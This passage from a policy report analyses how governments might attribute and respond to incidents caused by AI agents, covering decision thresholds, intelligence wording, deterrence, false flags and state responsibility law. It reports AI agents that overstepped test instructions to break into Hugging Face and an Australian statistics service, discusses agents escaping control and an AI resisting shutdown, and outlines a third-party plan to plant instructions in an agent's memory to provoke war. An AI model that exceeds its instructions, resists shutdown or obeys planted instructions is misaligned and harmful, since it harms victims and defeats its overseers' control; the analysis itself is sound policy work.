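| Neutral defence costs 40 | 68% | None | Mobilise |
| Cooperating with a guilty state costs 120 | 68% | 17–80% | Neutral defence |
| Mobilising against an innocent state costs 200 | 68% | 33–90% | Neutral defence |
| An uncontrolled agent had a 5% chance at the start | 91% | 33–80% | Mobilise |
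| An uncontrolled agent had a 50% chance at the start | 35% | 33–80% | Neutral defence, by a small margin |

In general, neutral defence is best when *p* lies between N/C and 1 − N/M, where N is the loss from neutral defence, C the loss from wrongly cooperating and M the loss from wrongly mobilising. With C at 60 and M at 100, this range disappears once N reaches 37.5. The case for neutral defence therefore depends on keeping N small compared with both C and M. Backup systems and manual controls reduce N, which may be a better argument for them than any RAND participant gave.

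The result depends little on how often states fake evidence. With the other numbers unchanged, neutral defence is best for any faking rate between about 5 and 79 percent. Someone who agrees with Mandia that states mostly avoid false flags might put the rate at 10 percent, and should still not cooperate because of this trace. Above 79 percent, the trace becomes slight evidence that a state was responsible, since a state would then be more likely than an uncontrolled agent to leave it.

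Collecting more traces does not necessarily help. If no state would fake them, two independent traces of this kind would raise the chance of an uncontrolled agent to 98 percent. But a state that planted one would probably plant both, and allowing for that, the chance is about 28 percent, slightly lower than the 32 percent with one trace. A second trace that the state could not fake would raise the chance to 88 percent. Records that a model provider made before the attack are a good candidate, as long as the suspected state doesn't control the provider. Investigators should therefore spend their first hours on the evidence that would be hardest to plant, even if other evidence is easier to collect.

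The example leaves out several possible explanations, including terrorists and a subverted agent. The most problematic omission is the mixed case, in which a state released an agent and then lost control of it. The state would be guilty, but the victim might still need its help, because the state's engineers would know how the agent worked. The loss from cooperating would then be much less than 60, and mobilising might do considerable harm even though the accusation was true. An official who expects a mixed case should be more willing to cooperate than the example implies.

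Expected harm may also be the wrong measure for a choice that could start a war between nuclear powers. An official might refuse to accept even a small chance of such a war, however low the expected harm. That official would favour neutral defence over mobilisation in a wider range of cases.

### What it costs to wait

Neutral defence gives investigators time, and the value of that time depends on what they can learn. In the example, officials have found a trace that a state might fake, and neutral defence throughout the crisis has an expected loss of 20 points. A provider's records might provide a second trace, equally informative and impossible to fake. If officials could act on those records, the expected loss would fall to about 8 points, because they would usually choose the response that fits the incident's origin. Waiting for the records is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than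 about 12 points. If each day of closed ports and disconnected hospitals adds 4 points, officials can wait nearly three days.

Even though OpenAI had all the records, it took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. An outside government without those records would probably need longer, so a plan that relies on identifying an agent's owner within three days is likely to fail.

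Officials can also lose evidence by waiting. An escaped agent gets harder to trace over time, as Bollinger and colleagues warn, and providers may delete their logs. Officials should ask providers on the first day to preserve those logs. This request belongs on any list of attribution-neutral measures because it takes almost no effort and helps whichever explanation is correct. When officials isolate a data centre, they should cut its outside connections but leave the power on so that investigators can still examine the machines.

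Delay is also risky whether the agent acted on its own or for an adversary. An uncontrolled agent can go on copying itself while governments hesitate to cooperate, and a hostile state can use the same days to prepare its next move. Officials can reduce both risks by starting the slow parts of each response early, as long as they can still reverse them. For example, they might open a line to Beijing to exchange technical warnings while quietly raising the readiness of their own forces. But if the Chinese government noticed the higher readiness, it might stop believing that the exchange was sincere.

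### Telling ministers how sure the analysts are

Ministers usually get their probabilities in words, and intelligence agencies have rules for choosing them. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets the rules for US agencies. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the British equivalent. Both use seven bands. The last column applies the costs in the example to the American bands, taking each band as the chance that a state directed the attack:

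| US term | US range | UK term | UK range | Best response in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% | Cooperate |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Cooperate |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% | Cooperate or neutral defence |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Neutral defence |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% | Neutral defence |
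| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% | Mobilise |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more | Mobilise |

Given these costs, a finding that a state "likely" directed the attack does not justify mobilising against it, though a minister might easily think it does. A finding that state direction is "unlikely" leaves the choice open, because that band includes probabilities above and below the one-third threshold. In that case, the minister should ask the analysts for a number. The British scale has deliberate gaps between its bands, which avoids arguments over whether 80 percent is "likely" or "very likely" but leaves no word for 38 percent.

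Both systems also have analysts state their confidence in the judgment, meaning how sound its basis is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. American rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. An American assessment of the example might read: "A state probably directed the attack. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on how often states fake such logs."

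Analysts assessing a possible false flag should include the possibility of deception in the likelihood they report, and use the confidence rating for their doubt about the faking rate. In this case, the possibility of a fake lowers the likelihood of an uncontrolled agent from 80 to 32 percent. If the analysts instead reported "very likely", at 80 percent, but with low confidence because the trace might be a fake, the minister would see the words "very likely" and cooperate.

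American agencies have long been confused on this point. A paper by the National Intelligence University, completed in 2019 and released in 2024, found that the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence. It also found that agencies disagreed about what should determine a confidence level, with some counting the potential for deception and others not. Senior readers found statements of confidence confusing, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper raised the question of whether agencies should stop using confidence levels. Private companies have copied the American scale with small changes. The security company Sophos lets its researchers claim high confidence only when the potential for deception is low, according to its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*.

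Two other American rules would help in a crisis. Analysts must assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event could have a large effect. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgment. In the example, they would tell the minister that an uncontrolled agent remains a serious possibility and that the investigators are waiting for the model provider's records, which could reverse the finding. The minister could then judge whether to wait another day for them.

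A government that hears an accusation from an ally is unlikely to get this much detail. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that the states it examined gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their public attributions. A government asked to join in sanctions may therefore not know whether the accusation is 60 or 95 percent likely to be right.

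### Responses that officials could not take back

Unlike a mistaken decision to mobilise, which can in principle be reversed by recalling ships, some responses to an uncontrolled agent are irreversible. In the second turn of RAND's exercise, participants discussed counterattacks that ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three of the most extreme options, choosing ones that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, on its own and with worldwide effect.

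A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. The strongest effects are limited to a fairly small area, so covering an area the size of the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect its computers, while the electricity grid that people depend on could collapse. Other nuclear powers would probably see the launches as the start of a nuclear attack.

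The most practical way to shut down the internet might be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks store copies of the directory, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would require cutting off more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

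*Counter-AI programs.* Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would spread across computers and use up the processing power the agent needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the agent and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but they do not exist yet. A program strong enough to defeat an uncontrolled agent might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is a reliable solution and that governments should put more effort into prevention and plans agreed in advance. His study assumes that somebody has already established that an uncontrolled AI is responsible and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. Participants in the first turn of RAND's exercise did not have that finding. If it were wrong, a nuclear pulse would be a nuclear strike on countries that had done nothing, or on a hostile state that had so far used only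 software.

Hunter/killer programs would cause another problem even if the finding were right, because to be effective they would have to break into computers in other countries and delete what they found there. The owners of those computers would see an unknown AI agent attacking their networks, and their governments would have to decide whether someone had sent it.

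## Deterrence and escalation when a machine may have acted alone

Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Strategists developed most of the theory during the Cold War and assumed that human leaders would decide whether to attack. If an AI agent may have acted alone, the victim can't be sure that any leader made that decision.

### What punishment and denial each need

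Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt attackers afterwards, while deterrence by denial means convincing them that an attack would probably fail. Karl Mueller of RAND compares the two in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes mainly about attacks by one great power on another's AI industry, but most of his reasoning also applies to attacks by AI agents.

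Punishment deters only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The victim can find out who was responsible.
2. The culprit could have chosen not to attack.
3. The culprit knew about the threat beforehand and believed the victim would carry it out.
4. The punishment would cost the culprit more than the attack gained.
5. The culprit expected to avoid punishment by holding back.

The owner of an uncontrolled agent doesn't meet the second condition, because the owner never decided to attack. Punishing that owner therefore can't discourage such a decision, though it might make other owners more careful.

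Deterrence by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed, doesn't require the victim to identify the attacker. A hospital with separate backups and well-guarded passwords is hard to cripple, whether the intruder is an AI agent run by a foreign intelligence service or one that escaped from a test. These defences deter only attackers that weigh their chances of success. An uncontrolled agent may attack anyway, but the defences can still stop it.

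Denial has its own weaknesses. Mueller points out that defenders pay most of the cost in advance and that an attacker can go for whatever they left unprotected. He adds that denial depends on attacks being expensive, because someone who can try for almost nothing has little reason not to. Agents worsen this problem by making attempts cheaper. If a successful theft is worth $1 million and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attempt is worth $100 on average. A human team that costs thousands of dollars per attempt wouldn't be worth sending, but an agent that costs $20 per attempt might be worth sending repeatedly.

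Punishment also becomes less effective when the victim often punishes the wrong party. Suppose a government would gain 60 points from a successful attack and has an even chance of success, so it expects to gain 30. Retaliation would cost it 100 points. But it might suffer retaliation even if it does nothing, because the victim could blame it for an accident or for somebody else's attack. The threat therefore deters it only if attacking raises its chance of punishment by more than 30 percentage points:

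| Situation | Chance of punishment if it attacks | Chance of punishment if it doesn't | Expected gain from attacking | Expected extra punishment | Is it deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim usually identifies the culprit | 70% | 0% | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| The victim often believes that "the AI did it" | 20% | 0% | 30 | 20 | No |
| The victim retaliates on mere suspicion | 70% | 50% | 30 | 20 | No |
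| The victim often believes that "the AI did it", but better defences halve the chance of success | 20% | 0% | 15 | 20 | Yes |

A victim that retaliates on suspicion punishes guilty governments as often as one that usually identifies the culprit. It still fails to deter them because it also punishes innocent governments, so a government gains little by not attacking. Better defences can restore deterrence even when attribution remains poor.

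### Blaming the machine

Many analysts worry that states will use AI agents to avoid punishment. They argue that an agent directed by a state can leave the same evidence as one acting on its own, and that a victim will punish an accident less severely than an attack. If both claims are true, a state can attack through an agent, call the result an accident and expect a lighter punishment.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that confident attribution will become impossible. That seems too strong, since providers were able to establish from their own records, at least to their own satisfaction, who had ordered the two large intrusions of 2025 and 2026. But a state can avoid leaving such records by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

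A recent American policy shows how a victim's own rules can reward a state for hiding its role. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a presidential memorandum issued in the summer of 2026 allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government supervision. If the intelligence agencies can't clearly show that a group is connected to a foreign government, officials are to assume it is a permissible target. The memorandum rules out operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force. A state that hid its connection to such a group would therefore probably risk little more than losing some servers. The policy covers criminal groups, not uncontrolled agents, but a similar default for agents would also reward states for hiding their role.

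A government that blames an attack on its AI agent acting alone has to admit that the agent was its own. The victim can then ask it to shut the agent down, hand over the logs and pay for the damage, and refusing would make it look guilty. The government could avoid these demands by never admitting ownership, but then it would be relying on anonymity, as state hackers did long before they had AI.

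The excuse that an AI agent acted alone also becomes less believable with use. Suppose a quarter of genuine accidents would benefit the agent's owner, while nearly all deliberate attacks would. Three incidents in a row that benefited the owner would then be about 64 times as likely if the owner had ordered them as if they were accidents. This helps little against a state that saves the excuse for one attack at the start of a war.

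Mueller gives another reason not to exaggerate the danger. An attack small or subtle enough to deny may also do less damage. This seems right for most sabotage, but it is less reassuring for a large attack that looks accidental, because the attacker is hiding its intent rather than the attack itself.

Deniability can help to prevent a war. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War, and Washington kept quiet about it, partly because publicity would have increased the pressure to retaliate. A president who wanted to avoid fighting China might likewise be glad to accept that a Chinese agent had malfunctioned. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, count deniability among the things that could keep proxy wars from drawing in great powers. However, they expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to erode it, whereas the argument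 that states can hide behind machines assumes the opposite. Both could be true in different cases, since an anonymous agent on a network is easy to disown, but a militia flying advanced autonomous drones probably got them from an outside sponsor.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

A victim might also mistake an accident for an attack by a rival. This would lead to war only if the victim retaliated before better evidence arrived and the rival then hit back.

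Just Security warns that a government losing control of an agent it had sent on a cyber operation could lead to a direct military confrontation. The agent would already be attacking real targets, so the victim would correctly conclude that a government had sent it and would misjudge only that government's intentions. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that AI-enabled hostile acts short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

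Past accidents show that a victim's disbelief doesn't always lead to war:

| Incident | First explanation | What the victim made of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American warship *Maine* exploded in Havana in 1898, killing more than 260 | Spain said the cause was inside the ship | A US naval inquiry blamed a mine; some later studies favoured an accidental fire | The United States went to war with Spain within ten weeks |
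| American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three | The United States said it had misidentified the building | China rejected the explanation | Protests and a diplomatic crisis, but no military retaliation |
| An Indian missile without a warhead landed in Pakistan in March 2022 | India said it had malfunctioned during maintenance | Pakistan questioned this and asked for a joint investigation | India dismissed three officers; Pakistan did not retaliate |
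| A missile killed two people in Poland in November 2022 | Some early reports blamed Russia | Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile | NATO took no action against Russia |

These well-known cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often accidents lead to war, but they suggest that a victim's existing intentions matter. Many Americans already wanted to fight Spain over Cuba, while China had little to gain from fighting the United States over the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade.

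Past missile accidents also show the value of evidence that the victim can check. NATO had radar data on the missile that hit Poland, and Pakistan could see that the Indian missile carried no warhead. Intrusions by AI agents rarely leave such clear evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole real passwords and code, and most of the evidence that the intrusion was accidental was in OpenAI's records.

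False alarms can be as dangerous as real accidents. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more missiles than the handful on his screen. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that an officer in Petrov's position would trust a modern AI system too much to overrule it. This is especially likely when the technology is new and people expect more of it than it can do.

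The owner of a malfunctioning system has to convince its rivals quickly that it did not intend an attack. In Red Horizon, a simulation described by Harvard's Davis Center, participants had 50 seconds to stop computers from launching missiles around the world. They asked how to shut the system down, whether Russia and China could see what was happening, and how to signal that it was an error. Someone had to cancel each system by hand. The simulation was a teaching exercise, not a study, but it shows how little time an owner might have to explain.

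Governments could prepare some of that explanation in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow. It would give governments a forum to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran a wargame on drones and uncrewed vessels in the Pacific. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the participants wanted the United States to lead in setting safety rules even if China didn't agree to them. One-sided rules could help a little, because a rival that knew how American drones normally behave could more easily recognise a fault.

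### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early study of how such machines might affect a crisis. Its wargame was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

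The researchers had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care much. But the conflict in the game escalated until people died, and Wong says that "it was a different game after that." The machines escalated in ways that the human players hadn't expected and couldn't manage.

Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. But an opponent can't see a software setting and may not believe what the other side says about it. If the opponent does believe it, a government whose machines open fire is unlikely to get much sympathy when it calls this an accident.

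Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict. Suppose a frigate slows and switches off its targeting radar to show that its crew doesn't want to fight. A human captain on the opposing side would probably understand, but an automated system might register only that the frigate had become an easier target.

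The researchers also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them means killing people. This fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Leaders may therefore react less strongly when an attack destroys only a machine, but this doesn't show how they would react if a machine attacked and killed people.

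RAND called the study exploratory, and its findings come from a single wargame. The published findings also address only part of the attribution problem, because they concern systems that belonged to known countries, and the main uncertainty was what those countries intended. A government that finds an unknown agent on a network may have to guess both who owns it and what the owner wanted.

### What has changed since 2020

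Armed forces have begun to use the kind of technology that RAND's players had to imagine. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, using AI to help combine intelligence, prioritise targets and plan strikes. The next step is AI agents that take actions themselves.

Language models have also made it easier to test how a machine might behave in a crisis. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines countries competing with guidance from AI models, which mostly play against other models. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini several strategic scenarios, had them respond to each other's moves and then asked them to discuss the lessons. The results suggested that AI strategists might trade dozens of moves a day, testing each other for weaknesses. Even models that identified the risk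 of escalation could be drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict.

Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he used few models and scenarios. Researchers would also need to run the same scenarios with people to learn whether the models escalate more than human strategists. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, review other experiments in which language models chose to escalate, sometimes by striking first or using simulated nuclear weapons. Rickli and Knappe caution that these were simplified games.

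This work casts some doubt on RAND's conclusion that machines will misunderstand human signals. A current language model can read a diplomatic note and explain what the sender probably wants, which the military systems of 2020 mostly couldn't do. But Mazarr's models could discuss the danger of escalation and still contribute to it, so a machine may understand a signal and still not respond with restraint.

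If governments used AI as Mazarr imagines, it would also be harder to tell whether a government had ordered a particular act. Suppose a president approves a general plan to put pressure on a rival, and an AI strategist makes 40 moves the next day, including one that cuts power to a port. The president set the goal, so the AI is a directed agent by the definitions used so far. But the president may never have considered an attack on a port and might have forbidden it if asked. The rival would be right to hold the government responsible, but could misjudge how far that government was willing to go.

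### Reasons to doubt that a machine will start a war

Much of the concern about AI and escalation rests on theory. *Algorithmic Stability*, published in 2024 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, objected that researchers had barely explored the claims beyond the existing literature. A good deal of history also supports the sceptics.

Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, because leaders have to decide to fight them. He expects great powers to remain fairly easy to deter from major wars, which would do them obvious harm. He sets aside the possibility of AI taking over military forces on a large scale and starting a war by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near future. His argument is a good reply to scenarios in which a single malfunction leads automatically to war. But an accident can influence the decision to fight, as the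 loss of the *Maine* did.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation and that armed forces want their systems to work. Both therefore have reason to keep a person in charge of the most dangerous decisions. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for an agent doing routine work on an office network, since nobody may have thought of that agent as a weapon.

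States have also shown restraint after cyberattacks, usually responding with indictments, sanctions or cyber operations of their own, and very rarely with military force. One reason may be that the attacks have seldom done enough damage to justify more. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. But he expects AI to change this, mainly by making up for the shortage of human experts, which has been the biggest limit on such operations. If he is right, we can infer less from past restraint about how states would respond to a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month.

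Kempkey and colleagues observe that none of the Cold War's proxy wars became a direct war between the great powers, but they attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked. Leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Patrons and proxies were also independent enough of each other that a patron could hold back. An AI agent could act too fast for leaders to have hours to decide, and no country has experience of an AI agent's red lines.

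Sceptics about the attribution problem argue that political context usually reveals the culprit, because few governments would attack a rival without some quarrel that helps to identify them. When hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, the studio was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, which North Korea had denounced months earlier. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within four weeks.

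An accident can also happen during a conflict. In February 1998 intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, and some of the traffic had passed through the Gulf. The intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had helped them. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, three months after jihadists had killed 17 people in and around Paris. Investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers.

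Context is therefore most useful for ruling out governments that had no reason to attack. It is much less useful for telling an attack by an obvious enemy from an accident at a bad moment, or from an attack by someone else who chose that moment deliberately.

### Provocation by a third party

Someone who wanted two other countries to fight could subvert an agent belonging to one of them and use it against the other. The plan would go like this:

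1. The third party plants instructions in an agent that belongs to country A.
2. The agent attacks country B.
3. B traces the attack to A's computers and concludes that A ordered it.
4. B retaliates, and A, which knows that it did nothing on purpose, regards this as an unprovoked attack.

This is easier than an ordinary false flag in one respect. The third party doesn't have to forge evidence against A, because the agent, the account and the computers really belong to A. A's denial won't help much, since a guilty government would deny it too.

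Experts consulted for a 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Rickli and Knappe list undetected manipulation by malicious actors among the reasons an agent may go "rogue". In such a case, even A's own engineers might report an accident. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, asks how states without nuclear weapons and non-state groups might use AI to put pressure on nuclear powers. They would have the most to gain from turning A's AI against B, as they could never do as much damage to B by themselves.

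An ally could also have a motive. Kempkey and colleagues point out that India and Pakistan now have opposing great powers behind them for the first time. A government losing a regional war might want its patron to join, and an apparent attack on the patron could bring that about.

The best reply is that such a plan could fail in many ways. The third party has to gain access to the right system and cause enough harm to provoke B, and B has to retaliate before anyone finds the planted instructions. B might respond mildly or blame someone else. If the plan is exposed, the third party will have made enemies of both sides.

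In 1954, Israeli military intelligence had agents plant bombs at American, British and Egyptian sites in Egypt. Israel hoped that others would be blamed and that Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egypt caught the agents, Britain withdrew its troops anyway, and Israel's defence minister lost his job over the scandal.

AI could make it easier for a group to provoke a war. The group could plant text in an agent's memory without sending people who might be caught, and it could try this on many agents at once. Most attempts would probably fail, but the failures might do the group very little harm. Terrorists who wanted a war for its own sake also wouldn't be put off by the small chance of success.

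A can reduce the danger by showing B the planted instructions, if it can find them. That requires A to let a rival examine a compromised and possibly secret system during a crisis. B would also have to consider that A might have planted the instructions itself as an excuse. Evidence that A sent B before the attack, such as a warning that it had lost control of an agent, would be harder to dismiss.

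### Threatening the agent itself

A government might still hope to deter an agent that nobody directed. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* questions whether human threats work on machines and argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. Those theories may still apply in part, but the conditions are demanding. The agent has to learn of the threat, believe it, have a goal that the threatened harm would set back, and be able to stop.

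The agents that attacked Hugging Face could read messages and change their plans, so a credible threat to their test scores might have stopped some of them. A threat to retaliate against the United States would probably not have changed their behavior.

Rickli and Knappe classify current agents as AI that gets its broad goals from people, as opposed to AI that generates its own. If they are right, governments can usually do more by influencing the people who build and run agents than by trying to influence the agents themselves. The threat of punishment could persuade a laboratory to contain its agents properly, even though it would have no effect on an agent that had already escaped.

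That could change with more capable systems. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned US senators that artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks) could produce a decisive new weapon, shift the global balance of power, help non-experts build dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor. He also warned that the race to build it could make countries less secure. He did not predict that any of this would happen. The agents that escaped in 2026 still fell well short of the independent actor he described, because their developers could shut them down.

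In the extreme case that Mitre describes, an AI resists being turned off because this would stop it from pursuing its goals. Such an AI would have something to lose, so a threat to shut it down could in principle influence it. There are several reasons to doubt that this would work in practice:

- *Copies.* An agent running on 1,000 computers may lose almost nothing if a government destroys ten of them.
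- *Assurance.* A threat works only if the agent can avoid the punishment by complying. Most governments would want to delete a dangerous agent whatever it did next, and a capable agent would probably realise this.
- *Pre-emption.* An agent that expects people to shut it down has a reason to hide, or to disable their systems first.

Assurance is also a problem between states, but governments have treaties, embassies and long experience of dealing with each other. They have no established way to make a promise to an AI agent, and few voters would want them to keep such a promise.

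Rewards may work better than threats in some cases. Mueller treats reassurance and reward as a third way to prevent attacks, alongside punishment and denial. Permission to stop without penalty was enough for the model Anthropic tested. It might not be enough for an agent whose goal required something its victims would not give, and a government would first have to find out what that goal was.

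## How a government can answer for or disown what its AI system did

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had only asked the agent to find figures on medicine spending, as part of an internal test. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), the agent got in on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, and it told the government on 10 September by writing to a general public inbox.

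Cory Alpert, a former White House official, points out in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026) that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. He argues that if a Russian or Chinese organisation had done the same thing, Australia would have assumed it was deliberate.

A government suspected of ordering what its AI system did has to work out whether it is legally responsible for the act and persuade the victim that nobody ordered it. These aims can conflict, because saying that it lost control of the system may be the government's best defence against a charge of aggression, but in saying so it also admits that the system was its own.

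### When an act counts as the state's own

Lawyers usually start from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. An act can be attributable in several ways:

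- *State organs* (Article 4). Whatever the armed forces, ministries and intelligence agencies do in their official capacity is an act of the state. Under Article 7 this remains true when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.
- *Bodies with public powers* (Article 5). The same applies to a company that the law authorises to do part of a government's work, such as running a prison.
- *Instruction, direction or control* (Article 8). A private group's act counts if the state ordered it or controlled the group in carrying it out.
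- *Adoption* (Article 11). A state can make an act its own afterwards. Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 and kept the hostages there, and the International Court of Justice treated the occupation as Iran's own act from then on.

Courts disagree about how much control Article 8 requires. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in 1999 that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, but the International Court kept its own test in 2007. Under the International Court's stricter test, a state that pays a hacking group and supplies its AI models is not automatically responsible for every intrusion by the group's agents.

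The victim also has to show that the act broke international law, which has no general ban on spying. Governments disagree about whether an intrusion that damages nothing violates another state's sovereignty. Britain has argued that there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace, while France takes nearly the opposite view. Copying Medicare statistics might therefore have been lawful under international law even if an American intelligence agency had ordered it, though shutting down a hospital would almost certainly be unlawful.

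### A military agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose a navy tells an agent to map the computer network of a rival's port, and the agent shuts down the cranes. The navy's state is probably responsible for the shutdown, although Article 7 was written with disobedient officials in mind, not software. If the agent is a tool, the state is responsible because the navy chose to use it, and if the agent is more like a sailor, Article 7 covers its disobedience.

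The system may not have malfunctioned. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) notes that an autonomous system can follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would not have wanted a person in the same position to do. The 2026 intrusions show that current models can also overstep their instructions.

A real malfunction may excuse the state. Article 23, on force majeure, covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. The Commission gives the example of bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into foreign airspace. The excuse fails if the state's conduct caused the situation or the state had accepted the risk. Armed forces that deploy agents knowing that they sometimes exceed their instructions would struggle to meet these conditions. A victim's lawyers would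 quote the US memorandum of January 2026, which called "imperfect alignment" a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

The articles contain no general requirement that the state meant to do harm, so intent matters only if the particular obligation requires it. Scholars disagree about whether an accidental attack can breach the ban on using force or only a deliberate one can. The answer affects whether the victim may claim self-defence.

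In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof described a related gap: an autonomous weapon can do something that looks like a war crime even though no individual acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody can be convicted. She proposed making states liable for such harm. Space law already holds states liable regardless of fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if the launch was private. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Moscow paid C$3 million. No similar treaty exists for AI agents, but one would let a state compensate a victim without either side having to settle what the state intended.

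### A private laboratory's agent

OpenAI is not part of the US government, and there is no evidence that officials ordered the Australian intrusion, so the United States is not responsible for the intrusion itself. The same rule applies to a Chinese laboratory. American officials might point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to assist intelligence work, but the law alone doesn't show that the Chinese government demanded help in a particular case.

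A government is more likely to be responsible for what an agent does when the laboratory using it is working for that government. Suppose an American company used an agent in the supervised cyber operations against criminals that the US government authorised in 2026. If the agent went beyond its intended targets and entered a foreign ministry's network, the intrusion might well count as an act of the United States.

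Even when a private act isn't attributable to a state, the state may have failed in its duty of due diligence, which is to take reasonable steps to prevent people from using its territory to harm other countries. The most relevant precedent is the Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors in 1946. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it decided that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for failing to warn ships. A country harmed by an AI agent could make a similar claim against a state that knew about the agent and gave no warning, without proving who had set the agent's goal.

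The duty can cover private industry too. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in Washington State.

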